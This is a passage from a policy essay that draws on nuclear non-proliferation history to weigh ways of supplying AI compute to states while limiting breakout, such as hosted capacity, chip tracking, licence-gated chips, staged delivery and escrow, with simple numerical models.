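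The project ran years late. Workers poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, a year before it was due to be finished. That October, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the consortium soon stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, restarted its old reactor and reprocessed about 8,000 fuel rods that had been in storage since the deal began. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and the consortium never finished either reactor.

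Each government blamed the other for the collapse. North Korea got the plutonium for its bomb from the plants and fuel rods that the agreement had left in place, not from the new reactors, which never ran. The freeze still stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years.

For AI, this suggests that careful rules about what to supply may do little to restrain a state that already has its own data centres and engineers. A provider would also have to decide what happens to those, because a recipient that is allowed to mothball a cluster can restart it.

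### Rival suppliers and unequal terms

Many states never accepted that suppliers were entitled to draw this line. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to enrich uranium under safeguards, and Saudi Arabia refused for more than a decade to give that up. According to Nephew, American officials explained that they had to judge each partner by its region, which sounded to the Saudis like discrimination. The Saudis could also point out that the United States had accepted enrichment in Iran and made a nuclear agreement with India, which has the bomb and has never joined the treaty.

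In July 2026 the United States gave way in its nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal and has examined its text, the two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense. If they then agree in writing, enrichment could begin at up to 5% and rise to 20% after a further study, possibly with American technology. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. The agreement also doesn't require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. In early December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would come into force that month.

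Saudi Arabia had long said that it could turn to China or Russia instead, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. That threat may have been weaker than it sounded. The Arms Control Association notes that neither country has sold the Saudis enrichment technology, and that Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. Selling fuel gives the company a good commercial reason not to teach its customers to make it.

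Still, Nephew (2026), in *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, thinks strict terms may have contributed to the United States losing business as Russia and China won reactor contracts. Nephew also thinks generous financing probably explains at least part of those countries' appeal.

AI companies have mixed interests in the same way. A company that sells access to its model by subscription loses if customers get the weights. A chipmaker gains from every chip it sells, whatever the customer does with it. A developer trying to catch up may give its weights away to win users. AI suppliers would therefore find it easier to agree on some lines than on others.

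### Training models and running them

In their two-part series on what Atoms for Peace can teach AI policy, Prasad and Hatz see AI's lack of an obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent as a central obstacle to a similar bargain. A provider could try to draw the line in several places.

| Possible line | The provider supplies | The provider withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Training and running | Compute for running finished models | Compute for large training runs |
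| Model weights | Answers from a model it hosts | The weights themselves |
| Chipmaking | Finished chips | The machines and skills for making chips |
| Dangerous capabilities | Models that pass agreed tests | Models that fail them, and help in building them |

The most natural line seems to be between training models and running them, because people benefit from AI by using it and most states don't need to train a frontier model. But this line has gaps, because the same chips can do both and, less obviously, because running models is a growing part of how developers train them.

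In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its weights, and each attempt uses the same kind of computation as answering a user's question. For a model with N parameters, producing a token takes about 2N operations, and learning from one takes about 6N. If the model learns from every token it produces, producing them accounts for a quarter of the operations. But chips are less efficient at running models than at training them. At the rates assumed earlier, 10% utilisation for running and 40% for training, producing the attempts takes 57% of the chips' time. If the developer trains the model on only the best quarter of the attempts, that share rises to 84%.

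These chips also don't have to sit next to the ones that adjust the weights, because they only need a new copy of the model from time to time. A recipient could therefore do most of the work of reinforcement learning in data centres licensed for running models, and adjust the weights in a much smaller cluster somewhere else. In the earlier example, 10,000 reserved chips produced five million tokens a second for a country of 50 million people. If each attempt at a task took 10,000 tokens, the same chips could make 43 million attempts a day.

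An agreement could count these operations towards its limit on training. Inspectors would then have to tell practice attempts from ordinary use, which would require knowing who is asking the questions and what happens to the answers. The limit would also have to keep falling as better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given capability.

### Model weights and chipmaking equipment

A provider can instead run the model on its own computers and send the recipient only the answers. This resembles the nuclear line in one respect, because the recipient gets the useful product but has to come back for more. A recipient that has the weights can keep using them indefinitely, because running a model doesn't use it up the way a power station uses up its fuel. The recipient can also copy the weights for almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on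 a one-terabyte drive.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. A recipient could steal weights or approximate a model by distillation. It may also have a legitimate reason to ask for the weights, such as keeping its citizens' medical records inside the country. If the provider agrees and installs the model in a local data centre, the recipient's government can gain access to the weights.

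Competition among suppliers also does more damage in AI than in the nuclear trade, because a developer that publishes its weights supplies the whole world, while a country that sells an enrichment plant supplies one customer. A rule against sharing weights therefore works only if every developer of comparable models follows it.

Chipmaking equipment is the closest AI counterpart to an enrichment plant. The provider would sell chips but not the means of making them, as nuclear suppliers sold reactor fuel but not centrifuges. The recipient would then depend on the provider for replacements. TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this is unlikely to last. It cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China and argues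 that Chinese companies can in time learn to make the equivalent. Export controls encourage them to do so by raising the reward for a substitute.

That objection is strong for China but much weaker for most states that might join a restraint agreement. Few of them could build an advanced chip industry in a decade or two, even with a powerful reason to try. Smuggling is a more general problem because any state with money can attempt it.

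The bigger weakness of drawing the line at chipmaking equipment is that it doesn't lengthen breakout time in the first few years after a large delivery of chips. A state with 5% enriched fuel still needs an enrichment plant before it can make a bomb, but a state with enough chips can start a forbidden training run as soon as it has installed them. Without the equipment, a recipient can't keep adding compute indefinitely, but the provider would also need to limit the number of chips.

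### Dangerous capabilities

The lines discussed so far concern inputs, but the danger comes from what a model can do. Prasad and Hatz therefore suggest if-then commitments. Developers agree in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and test their models for them. If a test finds one, agreed restrictions take effect. Otherwise, development may continue. This approach doesn't restrict farmers' advice services or school tutors, and nobody has to guess how much computation makes a model dangerous. It might also attract states that would resent a permanent limit on their chips.

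However, a test comes after the developer has built the model, or at least part of it. A state that learns its model can design a pathogen already has that capability, whereas learning that a reactor can make plutonium doesn't give anyone plutonium. The agreement then depends on the state deleting the weights or locking them away. Testing during training would help, provided the state reported the results honestly.

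A model can also pass a test and still be dangerous. If it fails a harmful task in all twenty attempts, its true success rate could still be nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. More attempts narrow that range, but they don't measure what the model could do with better instructions, new software tools or further training after the test. A recipient that wanted to keep its programme going could deliberately use weak instructions in the test.

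Capability tests fit the aim of a restraint agreement best, but a supplier can't enforce them by withholding goods at the border. It would have to inspect the recipient's models, and Prasad and Hatz accept that reliably verifying the safety of advanced AI is very difficult now. A workable agreement might use capabilities to define what it forbids and compute to identify which states could do it. A state with too few chips for a dangerous training run would then need little inspection.

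### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The AI Frontiers commentary rejects the whole nuclear framework. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses and that suppliers have nothing comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium to withhold. It also argues that the value of AI usually rises gradually with performance, while even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. It recommends building instead on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Other critics stress that software is hard to detect and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.

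If AI's value increases gradually, a recipient that exceeds a restraint agreement's limit by 10% may gain too little for anyone to punish it, and it can then do the same again. But the commentary concedes that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. That case, which worries supporters of a restraint agreement most, would be much more like acquiring a nuclear weapon.

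Hatz defends the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of 43 works. She finds that researchers' arguments seldom depend on the two technologies being alike. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, take warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and use the ambitious proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took international control seriously. It is also useful to learn when a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ.

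Her sample cannot settle whether the comparison is useful on balance, because she included only works that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain to derive lessons for AI. Researchers who thought the exercise pointless were unlikely to appear. The review and the critics also agree on a good deal, since many of the 43 works warn against simply copying the IAEA. The sharper disagreement is over inputs. AI Frontiers argues that chips are too hard to contain, while Mauricio Baker, whose work is in the review, argues that verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments develop the methods in time and inspectors concentrate on chips.

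The history supports the defenders on supplier politics. Rival exporters, including the two superpowers, agreed on common terms once they saw a shared danger, and their customers resented terms that differed from one state to the next. Neither fact depends on the physics of uranium, so AI suppliers would do well to agree on what to withhold before they start competing for recipients, and to set terms they are willing to offer all of them. But Boudreaux and colleagues, in another study in the review, caution that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. The United States and China may not yet see AI that way. Prasad and Hatz also fear that restricting chips could deepen the divide between the two countries and speed up the race.

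The critics are right about what happens after delivery. Nuclear suppliers could leave a reactor and its fuel with a customer because the customer lacked the other plant needed to make a bomb from them. That may partly explain why Miller found so little connection between power reactors and weapons programmes. An AI supplier can't get the same protection by supplying chips or weights and withholding something else. A recipient with enough chips and capable engineers can switch from running models to training them in the same building, so the supplier has to control how the recipient uses the chips for as long as they work.

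## Can benefits be given so that little capacity remains after a breach?

The simplest way to control how a recipient uses chips is to keep the chips in another country and let the recipient use them remotely. The table roughly compares this with other ways of giving a benefit. With metered access, the provider measures how much the recipient uses and can limit it.

| Benefit | Worth to the recipient | What it keeps after a breach | How easily the provider can withdraw it |
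|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | High, because it can buy what it most needs | Whatever it has bought | Easily for future payments, not at all for past ones |
| Medicines and other finished goods | High where they are scarce, but they add little independence | Almost no AI capacity | Easily in practice, but at a cost to patients |
| Metered access to a model | High for public services | Saved answers, software and skills | Within minutes |
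| Computing hosted abroad | High, since it can also train small models of its own | Downloaded models and its engineers' experience | Within hours |
| Local data centre under joint control | Higher, since data and jobs stay in the country | The building, the power supply and any chips it can seize and unlock | With difficulty, unless the chips themselves can refuse to work |
| Owned chips | Highest for a state that wants independence | The chips | Not at all, except by refusing replacements |

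Withdrawing a benefit can be politically hard even when it is technically easy. A provider could stop shipping cancer drugs, but it might hesitate to punish patients for a violation in a data centre, and the recipient may count on that. The jointly controlled data centre is the hardest design to judge, because how much capacity the recipient keeps after a breach depends on how well several safeguards work.

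### Checking what the chips are doing

A cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using, how heavily it uses them and how much data passes between them, without reading the customer's files. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls during the day.

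Scher and colleagues would use these differences to inspect data centres. Operators would declare each job, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the site's power use, heat and network traffic. They would also rerun some jobs to see whether the results matched. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 jobs in a month, and 100 of them are really parts of a forbidden training run. If inspectors rerun 300 jobs at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 100. This takes about 3% of the computing used for the original jobs, if the jobs are of similar size, but rerunning jobs can't detect work on chips the operator never declared.

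Belfield describes a check that reveals less about the customer. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

These methods are least reliable for reinforcement learning, because a model's practice attempts look much like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues call research on verification "nascent" and would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. They note that the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

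American law has focused on who rents the chips. A 2023 executive order called for reports on large foreign cloud jobs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule limits the computing power that Chinese companies can get from data centres abroad. The White House has also added terms on such access to a pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In a restraint agreement, the recipient would be an approved customer, so the provider would also need to know what the recipient was running.

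### Limits on linking chips into clusters

During training, groups of chips must regularly combine the updates they have computed. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one exchange can involve 140 gigabytes. The exchange takes about three seconds over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, but 45 seconds at 25 gigabits a second, and the chips may sit idle for much of that time. An answer to a user is only a few kilobytes, so a slow link hardly affects it. Large models still need fast links within a small group of chips, but the provider can slow the links between groups.

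Scher and colleagues think slow cables could effectively limit a data centre to running models rather than training them, given the algorithms of 2025. But a recipient that seizes the site can replace the cables, so the limit lasts longer if the manufacturer builds it into the chips. Belfield suggests states could sell such chips to countries that would not be allowed normal ones.

A mild version of this limit has already failed to stop a capable developer. American export rules of October 2022 restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, for the Chinese market. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The H800's links were still more than a hundred times faster than 25 gigabits a second, so this is weak evidence about a strict limit, but it does show that engineers will work around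 a constraint. Belfield accepts that better methods of training across scattered chips would weaken the case for his proposals.

### Chips that report where they are

To check a chip's location, a trusted computer nearby sends it a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. Moving a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds to the reply time, which is much easier to detect than the few microseconds Belfield gives.

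Chip tracking is the closest to use of the controls discussed here that involve the chip itself. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since said it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track its chips for government audits.

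Foster sponsors the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act was not yet law.

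The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the department could choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of a location signal. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move or return chips beforehand, so Rehman argues for random inspections. The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so they might arrive about four years after the bill passes. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, lists checks on what chips are running among the matters to be studied.

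Even a perfect location check would do little against a breakout, because the recipient, unlike a smuggler, doesn't have to move the chips. The check would mainly help inspectors notice if the recipient moved some chips to a hidden site.

### Chips that need permission to run

A stronger control would make chips stop working after a breach. The manufacturer would add a small security processor to each chip. The provider would issue a signed licence with an expiry date, and the processor would check the signature and let the chip run until that date. If the provider didn't renew the licence, the chip would slow down or stop.

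A shorter licence protects the provider better because it limits how much computing the recipient can do after a breach. If a recipient seized 100,000 H200s just after renewing a 30-day licence, it could complete about a fifth of a training run the size of Grok 4's before the chips stopped working. With a six-month licence, it could finish the run. But a shorter licence also gives the recipient less time to find other computing power if the provider refuses to renew.

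A state that has seized the chips can also try to defeat the control in its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal controls would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be available in months. Making new chips with the controls could take another four years, although they think adapting existing chips might take only one or two. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress on these controls.

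Those estimates assume a capable state that tampers in secret because it would face serious consequences if caught. A state that has broken out openly has already accepted those consequences, so it can attack the chips with every tool it has. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how well such controls would withstand a well-resourced adversary.

The Chip Security Act isn't meant to create controls of this kind. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, reports in its defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, that an earlier version said nothing in it should be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia opposes kill switches. Even a buyer that never plans to misuse its chips has good reason to avoid ones that a foreign government can turn off.

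### Delivery in stages

Staged delivery needs no new technology. The provider sends a batch of chips, inspectors confirm that the chips are in the right place and being used for permitted work, and the provider sends the next batch. The Agreed Framework with North Korea used the same principle.

Suppose a provider delivers 100,000 H200s in ten equal batches. If the recipient breaks out after the third batch, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 16 months. If it waits until after the tenth, the run would take under five months, the same as if all the chips had arrived on the first day. Staging therefore leaves the recipient with less capacity only if it breaks out before the last delivery.

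A permanent ceiling would limit the remaining capacity further. The provider could stop at 10,000 chips, with which the same run would take four years, and then supply a new chip only when the recipient returns an old one. The new chips would have to be no faster in total than the ones returned, or the ceiling would rise with each generation. Scher and colleagues propose a similar global limit on annual chip production, which would let states replace ageing chips but not build up stockpiles.

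### Belfield's agreement and the MIRI draft

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import state-of-the-art chips only if an international agency found that the state regulated frontier AI properly. Members would first set up a registry of chips, which could initially rely on reports from just six companies. They would then add random audits, later build controls into the chips, and eventually refuse chips to states outside the system.

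Belfield expects this refusal to work because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a state cut off from them soon can't compete at the frontier. Belfield cites a projection that a frontier training run could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. A state with 100,000 H200s would need about 158 years to complete such a run.

But old chips fall behind only while the frontier keeps advancing. Belfield's argument therefore applies better to his own agreement, under which certified states keep developing frontier AI, than to one that halts frontier development.

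A draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than were used for some of the strongest openly available models of 2025. A state with 100,000 H200s could pass that limit in about seven hours, so Scher and colleagues can't rely on chips becoming obsolete.

The draft would instead require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. A smaller cluster would take about two years to reach the limit. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely while inspectors monitored the work. Concentrating the chips would also make them easier for other states to disable. The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, because a state that built a chip industry as a member and then left could supply itself for many years.

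A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove its clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes access to the coalition's computing clusters as a natural inducement to join. In principle, a state could therefore use the coalition's clusters for decades and still have almost no computing capacity when it left.

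A state that leaves an agreement to build a forbidden model has no reason to help destroy its own chips. Scher and colleagues recognise this, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed. Their draft agreement allows other members to respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. They also mention stronger options that the draft does not require, including kill switches that the United States and China could use on each other's clusters, licences that several countries must approve, and hosting in third countries that could confiscate the hardware. Without these, how much capacity a determined violator keeps depends largely on whether others are willing to use force.

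### What the recipient risks

A control that can stop a forbidden training run can usually also stop a hospital's software. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to give up its clusters, even if it had paid for them and was leaving because other members had broken their promises. A government that foresees this may refuse the offer, or accept it and hide some chips as insurance.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A state with a hidden reserve of 90 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than eleven months.

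Suppose a provider offers a state either 100,000 H200 chips to keep or the use of 100,000 identical ones in the provider's own country. In both cases the state promises to use them only to run approved models.

| | Owned chips | Hosted capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient, the day after it breaks its promise | Has 100,000 chips and can start a forbidden run at once | Has trained staff and downloaded files, but must find chips elsewhere |
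| The provider, on the same day | Can refuse spare parts and replacements | Has all 100,000 chips, worth roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices for H100s |
| The recipient, if the provider stops without cause | Keeps its services running as the chips age | Loses its services that day |

The provider prefers hosting the chips to handing them over. A recipient with its own chips might need 14 months to produce a forbidden model, including experiments. Suppose it would need five years without them. Using the earlier values, with a frontier model worth 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, the provider must offer a benefit worth 8.8 a year to keep the recipient in the agreement if the recipient owns the chips, but only 5.9 if the provider hosts them. If the computing is worth 6 a year to the recipient, the agreement therefore holds only with hosting.

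The recipient prefers to own the chips, even if it has no interest in a frontier model. Suppose it sees a 10% chance each year that the provider will permanently end the service over an unrelated dispute. Hosted capacity is then worth 6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 31.6. Owning the chips is worth 37.0 if the provider keeps them up to date until a dispute and they lose 30% of their usefulness each year afterwards. A request for chips is therefore weak evidence that a state plans to break out.

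The provider could close the gap either by raising the value of the hosted service from 6 to about 7 a year or by reducing the chance of an unjustified cut-off to just below 7%. The second option may be cheaper, but it works only if the recipient believes the chance has fallen.

### Making hosted capacity safer to accept

The provider could share the decision to end the service with other states. Suppose five states vote each year, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to cut off a recipient that has done nothing wrong. If ending the service takes three votes, the chance of an unjustified cut-off falls to about 0.9%, and hosted capacity becomes worth 55.7 to the recipient, much more than owning the chips under the original terms. But if all five must approve each renewal, the chance rises to 41% and the value falls to 12.8. Requiring several countries to approve a licence can therefore make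 the recipient less secure, depending on how many must agree.

The calculation assumes that the five states decide independently. If three of them are close allies of the provider, they may all follow it, and the recipient is hardly safer than before. The chips also need to be somewhere the provider can't unplug them, such as a neutral country, which would need to resist pressure from both sides.

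Escrow is another way to protect the recipient. The provider deposits, say, two years' worth of payments with a neutral institution. If the provider stops the service without a finding that the recipient broke the agreement, the recipient gets the money. If there is such a finding, the money goes back to the provider. This makes an arbitrary cut-off expensive and helps the recipient pay for a replacement, but money won't restore a hospital's software immediately, or at all if nobody else will sell the service. The institution also needs access to the inspectors' evidence, or it will have only the two governments' accusations to judge by.

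To cover the gap, the recipient could keep a small stock of chips at home for essential services. At the rates assumed earlier, 200 H200s could produce 100,000 tokens a second, or more than 400,000 tokens a day for each of 20,000 doctors. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take almost 200 years on so few chips. But under the much stricter MIRI limit, even this reserve would need monitoring, since it could perform 10²⁴ operations in 145 days. The recipient would also need a copy of a model to run on the chips, and it could keep that copy after a breach. A model made for medical work would be safer than the provider's best general model.

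A recipient could also ask several suppliers to guarantee its service, so that another takes over if one withdraws. The nuclear trade has a limited version of this. Since 2019 the IAEA has held a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that can't buy fuel elsewhere. A guarantee for AI would need spare computing capacity and regular tests to confirm that the recipient's software works on the other suppliers' systems. The suppliers would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and who decides. Otherwise a recipient caught training a forbidden model could switch to another supplier and continue.
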